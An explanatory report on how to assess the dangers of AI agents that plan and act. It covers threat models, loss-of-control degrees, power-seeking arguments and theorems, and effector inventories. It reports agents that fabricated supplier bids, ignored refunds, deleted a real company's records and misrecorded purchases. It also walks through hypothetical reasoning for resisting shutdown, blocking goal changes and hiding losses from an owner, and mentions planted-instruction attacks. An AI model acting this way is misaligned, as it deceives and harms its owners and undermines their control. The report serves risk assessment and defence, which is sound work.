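# Assessing the dangers of AI agents that can plan and act in the world

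## What a threat model of an AI agent contains

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions with little human direction. It keeps working, using tools such as a web browser or an email account, until it reaches the goal or gets stuck, whereas a chatbot stops after giving its answer. An agent can therefore do damage that a system confined to answering questions could at most suggest. Developers, governments and independent researchers now try to assess that danger. Their work raises three questions: which capabilities make an agent dangerous, how the threat compares with that of emulations (software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would), and where an assessor with limited time should look first.

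The idea of an agent predates current technology. In 1950 Claude Shannon, a founder of information theory, built a metal mouse that found its way through a maze by trial and error. Most agents today consist of a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, plus "scaffolding", software that turns the model's output into clicks, commands or messages and feeds the results back in. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) reports no agreed line between agents and other systems, and proposes treating agency as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the more it plans for itself, and the more directly it acts. For example, a program that plays a strategy video game plans for itself but acts only inside the game, while a chatbot that advises a hacker deals with the real world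 but leaves all the acting to the hacker.

### One plan and four sets of tools

Suppose the owner of a small firm that sells garden furniture online asks an agent to raise revenue. The agent reads the sales records and plans to write to old customers with an offer, buy some advertising, and change the prices of slow-selling items. Planning means choosing actions by predicting their consequences and comparing these with a goal. Here, the agent predicted that the letter would bring some customers back and that the discount would earn more than it cost. A script that sends the same letter every March involves no prediction, so it isn't planning. A plan can also contain instrumental goals, such as a larger advertising budget, which are worth pursuing only because they help with a further aim.

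At first the agent can only give advice. The owner reads its plan, strikes out the silly parts and carries out the rest. If the agent proposes a discount the firm can't afford, the owner has a chance to notice.

Then the owner gives the agent an email account. The letter now goes out without anyone reading it first, and a false claim about a product can reach thousands of customers before the first complaint arrives. The agent can also ask other people to do things. With a payment card, it can spend real money on the advertising in the plan and buy services that the owner never thought of. With access to the firm's server, it can change prices in the live shop, and the same login may let it copy or delete the customer database.

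The wording of the plan stays the same throughout, but at the start a bad step had to get past the owner, and by the end it takes effect within seconds, in places where some of the damage is permanent. The tools also give the agent new abilities in combination. An email address and a payment card together are enough to open accounts with many outside services, though neither is usually enough alone.

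These tools are effectors, the general name for anything through which an agent changes the world outside itself. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) uses the word only for the means by which a system manipulates its physical environment, which is too narrow for agents that act only through computers. Toner and colleagues point out that a program that manages a shop's stock over the internet can hire people and order goods without any robot. Even the advice-only agent has an effector of a sort if its owner approves everything without reading it.

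Real cases already look much like the furniture firm. In an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small vending business. Claude had an email address, a money balance and human helpers who charged by the hour for physical work. In a second phase, Anthropic added a customer database and better inventory tools. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes Luna, an agent that manages a shop in San Francisco. Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after forgetting the policy it had written.

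### What an agent can do and what it would do

A capability is what a system can do when it tries. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical version of this definition, in which having a capability means that the system would reliably succeed if it "tried". The word is in quotation marks because measuring a system's best performance doesn't require settling whether software has intentions. A propensity is how readily a system does something when it has the chance. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, define capability as what a system can do with ideal prompting and enough resources, and propensity as what it tends to do in actual use, with the ordinary instructions and safeguards in place.

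The furniture agent may well be able to forge a quotation from a rival supplier, but whether it would do so in a bad month is a separate question. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that, in a simulated year of running vending machines, Claude Opus 5 reached a record mean balance of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. Almost any language model could write a fake bid, so the test was informative about propensity, though only in a simulation. Propensity is also less stable than capability, since an agent's conduct may change in a bad month while its skills stay the same. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of small businesses managed by agents, many of which went bankrupt, and found that the pressure to recover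 losses can change which tools the agents choose.

A threat model puts these pieces together. It is a stated account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and with which abilities and access. One threat model for the furniture firm might run as follows:

- **Harm:** customers pay for things they never ordered.
- **Source:** the agent itself, aiming at this month's revenue figure.
- **Steps:** it adds a paid warranty to existing orders, charges the saved cards, and answers complaints with delays.
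- **Abilities:** working with the shop's database and writing plausible messages.
- **Access:** a server login that reaches payment records, and an email account that nobody reviews.

Writing down a threat model lets an assessor check each line. If one line no longer holds, the agent often can't cause the harm by that path. For example, if the login doesn't reach the payment records, the agent's skill with databases no longer matters for this particular harm.

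Published threat models differ most on the source of the threat. Traditional computer security assumes an attacker outside the system. *PropensityBench* (2025) instead treats the agent as the threat actor, gives it simulated dangerous tools, and measures how often it crosses safety boundaries under pressure. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) assumes the agent is benign but fallible, and identifies the basic problem as agents having more authority than their tasks need. The obvious next step for an evaluator is to test the agent's behavior under pressure if it is treated as the threat actor, or to review which accounts it can log in to if the concern is excess authority.

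### Three sources of harm

An agent can pursue a goal that nobody intended. The owner of the furniture firm wants a healthy business but asked for revenue, which the agent can raise by discounting so deeply that every sale loses money. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this goal misspecification, in which the stated goal is an imperfect stand-in for the real one. The report distinguishes it from goal misgeneralisation, in which the system draws the wrong lesson from its training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

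An agent can also pursue only its assigned task, but do so recklessly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) defines recklessness as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The incidents happened during hacking exercises in which the models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned exercise in any of the four incidents.

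The same action can fit either description. The invented supplier bids could come from an agent that cares only about the balance, or from one that is doing its job with no regard for suppliers. Rerunning the situation with one fact changed gives some evidence about which one applies. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5, the model in another incident, barely changed its behaviour when Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Better instructions would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but it is much less clear that they would have with Mythos 5.

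The remaining source is a malicious person, either the user or an outsider who plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email to the firm. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) separates these cases because they call for different behaviour. The agent should refuse a malicious user, but when an outsider has planted instructions, the user's request is innocent. The paper adds the case of a well-meaning user who doesn't see that a request is dangerous in the current surroundings. The agent is supposed to spot that risk for the user, and an agent that fails to may be reckless or merely mistaken.

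*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) similarly sorts risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent, into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks are harms from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault. Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside, arguing that ordinary testing should make severe harm from them unlikely. Recklessness somewhat weakens that argument. It can look like a mistake, but Anthropic classes it as misalignment, partly because the models had evidence of the danger and discounted it. Shah and colleagues also warn that a risk can fall into more than one area, for instance when a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it.

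The discussion here focuses on unintended goals and recklessness. It also covers people directing agents to do harm where this involves the same capabilities, since an agent that can break into a server by its own choice can also do so on a criminal's orders.

### Degrees of loss of control

The most serious outcome in most threat models is loss of control, when people can no longer reliably steer, correct or stop an AI system. This is different from misalignment. As Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a system with the wrong goals may still be under control if the safety measures around it are good enough.

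Official definitions of loss of control differ in how severe the loss must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read literally, that covers an agent that ignores a single instruction. Bengio and colleagues use a much stricter definition, which requires that the system operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

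Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, only 12 of which had enough detail to estimate their economic cost. They arranged the 12 by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and proposed three degrees of loss of control.

| Degree | Severity and persistence | Example | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
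| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and recovery is slow | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent | Human extinction | 4 |

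Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in losses. They started from the $1 billion threshold at which a 2011 United States government assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, and adjusted it for inflation. By that standard, the furniture agent could ruin the firm and still have produced only a deviation. They reserve the term "loss of control" for the bounded and strict degrees, though they allow that some deviations may be early warnings of worse outcomes.

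The degrees are more useful as rough labels than as measurements. Severity and persistence differ, but Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both, so their graph cannot show an enormous harm that ends quickly or a modest one that nobody can stop. They acknowledge that cost is an imperfect proxy. Uuk and colleagues summarise the bounded degree as high severity with low persistence. This simplifies the original definition, in which containment is possible but may be very expensive.

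### Why ability is only part of the assessment

Bengio and colleagues name three factors behind loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and an environment that gives the system the opportunity. Stix and colleagues concentrate on the environment because an agent's surroundings are much easier to find out about and change than its capabilities and propensities. Researchers don't agree on which capabilities and propensities could cause loss of control, what smaller skills make them up, or at what level they become dangerous, and they have no settled way to account for several moderate capabilities in combination.

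They divide the agent's surroundings into access, permissions and deployment context. Access, which they call "affordances", means the resources and opportunities an agent has for affecting the world. Permissions are its authorisations to use them. An agent may be able to open and read a social media site, for example, but have no permission to post. Deployment context is the combination of the job and the setting. An AI system that transcribes archived papers for an army poses far less risk than one that helps to select targets, though both are in a military setting. In the furniture firm, the server login is access, and a rule that the owner must approve any large price change limits the agent's permissions. The same agent with the same login would pose a greater risk at a company that supplies hospitals, purely because of the deployment context.

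*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to a personal agent built with OpenClaw. It starts with what the user could lose, traces how an attack could cause each loss, and estimates how much isolating the network and narrowing the agent's access would reduce the risk.

Stix and colleagues concede the main limits of this approach. Restrictions make an agent less useful, so owners will feel pressure to loosen them, and a more advanced system might persuade people to grant it more access or find its own way past the restrictions. Restrictions protect the firm only if the agent can't get around them, so their effectiveness still depends on the agent's capabilities.

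### The order of an assessment

An assessment therefore needs both halves, and the order matters because each step narrows the next.

1. **Describe the agent.** The assessor records the model, the scaffolding, the goal as the owner worded it, and the setting in which the agent will work.
2. **List its effectors.** For the furniture firm these are the email account, the card and the server login, with the permissions attached to each, and any people who act on the agent's advice.
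3. **Test its capabilities.** The list of effectors shows which ones matter. A server login makes hacking skill relevant, and an email account makes persuasion relevant.
4. **Judge its propensities.** Here the assessor looks at how the agent behaves under realistic conditions, including bad months, and at the record of similar agents in real use.
5. **Rank the dangers.** The assessor compares the threat models that have survived so far by how likely and how severe the harm would be.
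6. **Decide.** The owner can deploy the agent, deploy it with fewer permissions, or wait.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) follows a similar sequence for the danger that the company's models might sabotage its work. It starts with the threat model, then covers the models concerned, and then their capabilities and behaviour. Testing capabilities before propensities can also save effort. For misuse, Shah and colleagues accept inability as a safety argument on its own. If good tests show that a system can't cause the harm, evaluators don't need to work out how it would behave if it could. This argument depends on the quality of the tests, because a low score may mean that the testers didn't bring out the system's best performance.

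The decision also holds only while the description is accurate. Stix and colleagues recommend repeating the review at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. If the owner of the furniture firm approves an agent that has only email, then gives it the server login three months later, the assessor has to go back to the second step.

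## Deciding whether planning makes the agent dangerous

An assessor who describes the furniture agent needs to record whether it plans. Several researchers regard planning as the main thing that makes an AI agent dangerous. They argue that money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a capable planner will tend to seek them even if its owner never mentioned them. This idea is usually called instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals converge on the same instrumental goals.

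### How a harmless goal could lead to harm

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described several "drives", tendencies that an advanced AI system will have unless something counteracts them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, illustrated them with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play once it is turned off, so any plan that lets someone turn it off scores very badly. More computing power, matter and energy would let it play better, and its goal gives no weight to the people who were using those resources.

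In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned this into a general thesis. He argued that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain instrumental goals because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom proposed five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans, not because they feel an urge to file. Likewise, an AI agent with no survival instinct could avoid shutdown simply because it correctly predicts that shutdown would leave its goal unmet.

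Suppose the owner of the furniture firm tells the agent to raise revenue as much as possible over the coming year, and the agent compares plans by their predicted revenue. A plan with a bigger advertising budget scores higher. So does a plan that keeps the agent running at weekends, when the owner would normally switch it off. The owner may also worry about the losses on discounted tables and consider changing the goal from revenue to profit. That change would lower revenue, so a plan that prevents it scores higher too.

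The agent may write to the owner and ask for the money and the extra hours, which is harmless and possibly good advice. But the same comparison could favour taking the money from the firm's tax account without asking, or leaving the losses out of the monthly report. The owner would object to both, but the agent scores its plans on revenue alone, so it takes the objection into account only if it would hinder the plan from raising revenue.

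This applies less strongly when the resources aren't worth the effort, which Bostrom notes may happen if the agent lacks the technology to use them or faces rivals of similar strength. A modest goal protects less than it seems to. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has finished, it could still use more resources to check the count repeatedly, because each check makes it slightly more certain. It would stop only if checking had a downside or if it had something better to do. A small penalty for each further check would therefore restrain this agent more reliably than a small target would.

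Omohundro also expected AI systems to become better planners. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever and pay for every trip, so a system that can modify itself has a reason to remove such inconsistencies. Bostrom is less sure that this reason is strong. If nobody is likely to exploit an agent's inconsistencies, it loses little by keeping them, and removing them takes effort. The disagreement matters for current agents because their conduct can shift with small changes in their circumstances, and the argument from useful means works best for an agent that pursues one goal consistently.

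### Carlsmith's three conditions

Chess programs don't resist shutdown, even though they play far better than any human. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives three conditions that help to explain why. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, business strategy or persuasion. It does agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if that model is accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and its surroundings.

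A system without advanced capability may seek power but won't get much of it. For instance, the furniture agent might plan to prevent its own shutdown, but if its best idea is an email claiming that the off switch is broken, the owner would press the switch anyway. Carlsmith deliberately sets a low threshold for advanced capability, and accepts that some systems above it would pose little threat on their own.

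If a system doesn't do agentic planning, the usefulness of power has no effect on what it does. When a language model writes an excellent business plan on request, someone else has to adopt the plan, and the model hasn't necessarily chosen its words to make the business succeed.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, lacks strategic awareness. It plans, but its model of the world contains only the board. More computing power would probably help it win, but it cannot represent that fact or act on it. Carlsmith thought the same was true of self-driving cars, whose models covered the road and little else.

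The three conditions apply to the system as a whole, which can satisfy them even if none of its parts does. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's job with separate programs. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. The combined system pursues higher earnings even though no single program does. An assessor who examined only the language model inside the furniture agent could therefore miss that the whole agent meets the conditions.

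When Carlsmith wrote the report, he judged that existing AI systems were some mixture of non-planning and strategically unaware, but that is no longer a safe assumption. He suggests that a strategically aware system could answer, about as well as a person can, what would happen if it had more computing power and what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. Current language models can discuss both questions at length. It is harder to establish whether an agent uses its answers when it chooses its actions.

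Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking because it makes harm much harder to contain. Suppose a flawed AI system runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends power to only one of two towns. People may die, but engineers can find the fault and replace the system. If the system also tried to keep control of the grid, or broke into other computers to improve its calculations, the engineers would face an opponent that could adapt to their efforts, unlike contamination from a nuclear accident.

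### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) puts part of this reasoning into mathematics. In the paper's model, an agent moves from state to state by choosing actions, and a reward function gives each state a score. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns the highest possible total score. The researchers kept the agent's surroundings fixed, varied the reward function, and asked what most of the optimal policies had in common.

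A small decision tree shows how the counting works. On Friday evening the furniture agent has two choices, which lead to four states where it could end up for good:

- **Accept shutdown**
  - A: the agent is off
- **Keep running**
  - B: the shop specialises in tables
  - C: the shop specialises in benches
  - D: the shop specialises in sheds

Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to state A, or keep running, which lets it reach B, C or D. Suppose also that only the final state matters, and that the four states are worth 10, 6, 3 and 0 points in some order. State A is worth 10 points in 6 of the 24 possible orders, and B, C or D is worth 10 in the other 18. For three quarters of these goals, then, the best choice is to keep running, only because that leaves three outcomes open instead of one. None of the goals assigns any value to survival itself.

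The general proof swaps scores. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, exchanging the scores of A and B makes it best to keep running. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours running, so at least half of the ways of distributing the same scores must favour running or be indifferent. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raises this guarantee to three quarters for a small example in the original paper. It also suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for the video game character Pac-Man to die immediately, because staying alive leaves many more states within reach.

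Turner and colleagues also defined power numerically, as roughly the score an agent could achieve from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. If each final state gets a random score between 0 and 1, an agent with one available final state can expect a score of 1/2. With two, it can choose the better one, so the average rises to 2/3. With three, as in the furniture example, the average is 3/4.

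These results hold only under narrow conditions. The shutdown result applies to an agent that cares about its long-run average score, or comes close to doing so. An agent that cares only about its next step gains nothing from options that open up later. Gaining power can also delay an agent in reaching its goal. In one of the paper's examples, one route leads to three outcomes, while a second leads more directly to two of the same three. The first gives the agent more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the second is better for two thirds of goals, since most goals don't need the extra outcome.

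The theorems also assume that the world is finite and fully observable, and that the agent acts optimally. Real agents meet neither assumption. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies, which closes part of this gap. Turner and colleagues say they haven't proved that superintelligent agents will seek power, and don't yet understand when an agent's pursuit of power would take power from others.

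Some learned behaviour does fit the pattern. As Carlsmith recounts, OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but the hiders learned to take the ramps and lock them away before the seekers could use them. Carlsmith points out that it isn't clear how much the agents planned, and that the researchers seem to have designed the game to test whether the agents would learn to use tools.

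### From useful to catastrophic

Even if power is useful for most goals, an agent might not pursue it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe requires the third claim.

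Thorstad grants that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Agents usually have several goals, and may refuse to sacrifice the rest for one of them. If training has given the furniture agent a strong aversion to deceiving people, it may judge a plan to hide the losses worse overall, even if the plan would raise revenue.

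Carlsmith's partial reply is that ambition depends on circumstances. Few people try to start a billion-dollar company, because the odds are poor and the work is hard, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. If power became easy for an AI agent to get, its past modesty would be weak evidence about what it would do next. This is a good answer to people who think only a few greedy humans seek power, but a weaker one to Thorstad, because crossing the street, unlike robbing a bank, hurts nobody.

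Much therefore depends on how badly an agent's goals could go wrong. Thorstad observes that an AI system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it outweighed everything. The known examples of misaligned goals are much milder, and many come from very simple systems. In one, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests.

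He expects language models to do better because they understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research. That is reassuring about what the model understands, but only weak evidence of how it would act. Claude Opus 5 could surely have explained why forging a supplier's bid is wrong, yet it invented bids in the vending simulation. Still, inventing bids is very far from world domination, and Thorstad's point about the size of the gap holds.

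He is also sceptical of the theorems. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) raised five challenges to the leading ones, and the 2026 paper concludes that the theorems fail to establish the catastrophic version of the claim. The furniture tree illustrates the difficulty. It gives a reason to prefer staying on, but it contains no owner, so an assessor cannot use it to work out what the agent would do to the owner to stay on.

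The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, questions even the first claim. He imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires, and finds that it would lean towards keeping those desires, leaving less to chance, and giving itself more choices later. But these leanings may make such choices only slightly more likely than a random pick would, and having more choices later isn't the same as surviving or owning more. For example, gathering resources would only delay an agent whose sole goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as quickly as possible.

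The best reply to Gallow is that nobody gives an agent a random goal. Businesses will ask for revenue, market share or lower costs, often with no end date, and money and access help with all of these. But this reply also weakens the argument he was criticising, because if the actual goal matters, counting possible goals is not very informative, and developers can use their influence over the goal to make it safer. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they may not succeed.

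Developers might also train an agent never to consider plans that involve seizing power. Carlsmith would regard this as excellent news, but he suspects it is hard to do reliably, because the agent would have to keep passing over options that are useful according to its own model of the world. He also says this is one of the parts of the argument where its abstract concepts are most likely to mislead.

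On balance, instrumental convergence gives assessors good reason to test for particular behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, hiding information from the owner or gathering money the task doesn't need. It is a much weaker basis for predicting that a given agent will show them.

### Catastrophe without a planning agent

Some writers on AI risk think the attention to planning is misplaced, because an AI system could contribute to a catastrophe without planning anything. In the simplest case, a person does the planning. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, had no goals of its own, and the people behind it chose the target and worked out how to reach it. A tool that could find flaws in any software or design new pathogens would be dangerous in the same way, and might arrive well before an agent that could plan a seizure of power.

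AI systems could also cause harm by accident. One in charge of a power grid or a chemical plant could fail faster than anyone could respond. Carlsmith argues that such harm is easier to limit, because the system has only the power that people have already given it and won't try to keep that power when they intervene. This seems right for most accidents. But he concedes that pathogens and computer viruses are closer to his worry than nuclear contamination is, because they spread by copying themselves. If an AI tool helped to release one, switching off the tool wouldn't end the harm.

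People could also lose control gradually, by handing over one job at a time. The owner of the furniture firm might automate pricing this year, purchasing the next, and the accounts after that. Each change saves money, but after a few years nobody at the firm knows how to set a price or check an invoice. If most firms and government offices did the same, people could lose the practical ability to steer the economy, even if no AI system sought that outcome. This is one form of the structural risk that Shah and colleagues describe. Carlsmith also expects pressure in this direction, because human reviewers slow down fast systems. He notes that keeping a human step may make no difference if it doesn't really constrain the system.

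These routes show that a catastrophe doesn't require a planning agent, but a planner could still be harder to stop. A criminal with a powerful tool has limited attention and can be arrested. A firm that has delegated too much can hire and retrain people, at a cost, as long as nothing is working to prevent it. A capable planner could respond to each countermeasure, in many places at once.

If an assessor finds that a system doesn't plan, they can rule out the threat models in which the system itself gathers power or avoids shutdown. Those involving malicious users, accidents or excessive delegation remain, so the assessor still has to find out what the system can do and what it can reach. Scaffolding may turn a tool into a planner in an afternoon, so the assessor also has to check again if the owner adds any.

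### Telling whether a system plans

An assessor can mostly avoid the question of whether a machine "really" plans. Under Carlsmith's standard, a system counts as a planner if people can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it uses a model of the world to choose actions that serve its objectives. Impressive behaviour alone doesn't show that a system meets this standard. Squirrels bury nuts before winter, for example, but that doesn't show that they anticipate it. An assessor can learn more by changing something and seeing how the system responds.

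1. **Does the agent find another way when the usual one fails?** The assessor could tell the furniture agent that its advertising site has closed. A script would keep submitting the advertisement, while a planner would look for other ways to reach customers, ideally including some that nobody had listed for it.
2. **Does its model of the world include itself and the people in charge?** The assessor can ask what would happen if the owner cut its budget or switched it off, and then check whether the answer affects its choices. For example, the agent might behave differently when it learns that a shutdown is due before its task ends than when it learns that the shutdown is due afterwards.
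3. **How far into the future does the goal reach?** Delivering a quart of milk leaves little room for gathering resources, whereas a year of revenue leaves plenty. Memory matters here as well, because an agent that forgets everything overnight will struggle to carry out a plan that takes months.
4. **Which parts of the system do the planning together?** The assessor should include the scaffolding, any other AI systems involved, and employees who follow the agent's advice without checking it.
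5. **Why does the agent pass over plans that would give it more power?** It may give weight to the owner's consent, its training may have taught it to avoid such plans, or it may have failed to think of them. If it simply failed to think of them, the protection could disappear when the owner upgrades to a better model.

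## Listing the ways the agent can act on the world

A plan has no effect unless the agent can carry out its steps, so the assessor's next job is to list the ways the furniture agent can act on the world. The owner will probably remember the email account and forget that the server login also opens the customer database. It is safer to go through every login, card, phone number and connected device and list what someone with access to it could do, regardless of the agent's instructions.

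*Capability Risks*, from Singapore's government technology agency (GovTech), is a useful checklist of what an agent can do through software. It pairs each ability with ways it can go wrong. For example, an agent that sends official messages can make false promises to the public, and one that manages computer systems can raise its own privileges. The checklist doesn't cover hired workers or robots, so this inventory uses four broader groups: code and networks, money and contracts, people, and machines.

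The assessor records five things about each effector. Reach is what the agent could affect through it, and on what scale. Speed is how soon an action takes effect, which matters mainly relative to how soon anyone would notice. Reversibility is how fully someone could undo the action, and how much money or effort that would take. The assessor also records what permission the agent needs, and whether it could use this effector to obtain another one. A price change in the furniture shop takes seconds to make or reverse, but the firm may still have to honour orders placed in between.

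### Code and networks

What the agent can do through a computer depends mostly on its logins and on whether it can run its own programs. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank agents by how much control people keep. At most levels, developers decide which functions exist, and the model can do no more than choose among them. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code, so it can make tools that nobody listed in advance. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build agents that can do this beyond predefined limits. In an inventory, "can run code" therefore covers a large and open-ended set of effectors.

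Agents have already done damage with this group of actions, as when Claude Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records during a hacking exercise. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* discusses other incidents from 2026 that involved outside systems, including a breach of an Australian government health portal. In principle, an agent can act on any connected system if it has a password or can find a weakness. Backups may restore deleted records, but they can't help once a stranger has copied a customer list.

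### Money and contracts

Luna, an AI agent, manages a San Francisco shop for the company Andon Labs. The company gave it $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna could also use a company credit card, a phone and the shop's security cameras, as AI Directory's *Andon Labs opens San Francisco store managed by AI agent Luna* reports. It found contractors for painting and furniture, chose what to sell, and placed large orders that the shop didn't need.

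An agent like this spends its owner's money in its owner's name. The card limit caps what it can spend at once, but a contract can commit the firm to far more. Some sellers refund a mistaken order within a day, but a lease binds the firm for years.

The agent's records may not reveal the problem. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial where about 25 journalists at Fortune gave orders to Vendo, another Andon Labs agent. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then bought everything the night before the event. An assessor should therefore check spending against the bank statement, not the agent's notes.

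### People who are hired, asked or persuaded

Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes a shop where Luna, an AI agent, handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. At a café run by Andon Labs, an agent advertised for a barista, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers.

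These agents have less authority than the headlines suggest. Andon Labs legally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay. According to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026), the agent, Luna, only recommended dismissing an employee who ran late, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out.

An agent can also hire strangers for single errands. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets software advertise jobs and pay the people who do them. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 advertisements publicly visible on one day that month. The median pay was $25 per worker. At least 99 of the advertisements had come through channels meant for programs, and one account had posted 20 advertisements with a typical gap of 28 seconds. That looks automated, though a person can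 use these channels too. The site labelled the advertiser "human" on 300 of the 303 advertisements, including all those from program channels, so workers could not reliably tell who or what was hiring them.

The agent can also ask people to do things, which costs less than hiring them. The furniture firm's warehouse staff may follow an emailed instruction simply because their instructions usually arrive by email. Persuasion is harder, because the agent has to change someone's mind without paying them or having any authority over them. The agent's skill at persuasion needs a separate test, so for the inventory the assessor records only whom the agent can contact.

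### Machines

Today's business agents have the least reach over machines. Lukas Petersson, the head of Andon Labs, joked to Fortune that there is "no API for a coffee maker", meaning no standard way for a program to operate one, so the agents hire baristas instead. In *Amazon just put AI into human-trained store robots. Is this the future?*, Owens (2026) reports on a convenience-store trial of robots that ran on Amazon's cloud but still got much of their training from people.

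Some machines are easier for an agent to reach because they already take commands over a network. Google's *Focus on Agents*, a guide to security risks, describes a case where an attacker gets an agent to open someone's front door. Self-driving vehicles can already navigate without human input, and Mitchell and colleagues note that developers are building language models into robots.

An automated laboratory is a set of machines that mix, heat and measure samples according to instructions sent by computer. An agent with an account there could run physical experiments. The experiments it could run would depend on the chemicals and organisms in stock, which instructions the machines accept, and whether a staff member reads the order first. The agent could also use the results elsewhere, even after the laboratory closed its account.

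Weapons can act quickly and cause irreversible harm. Mitchell and colleagues describe autonomous weapons, which can engage targets without meaningful human control, as perhaps the most controversial area of development. For these systems, the permission to fire is the most important entry in the inventory. For an ordinary business agent, it is enough to check that no chain of accounts gives it access to such a system.

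### The furniture agent's inventory

The table covers the case where the owner has given the agent access to the email account, the payment card and the server login, and large price changes still need approval.

| Effector | Reach | Speed | Reversibility | Permission needed | Can it obtain another? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server login | Every price, order and customer record | Seconds | Prices: easy. Deleted records: only from a backup. Leaked data: none | The login, plus the owner's approval for large price changes | Yes: saved cards and any stored passwords |
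| Email account | Anyone with an address | Seconds to send, hours or days for an answer | A correction may help, but nobody can unsend the message | None, since nobody reviews it | Yes: accounts with outside services, help from people |
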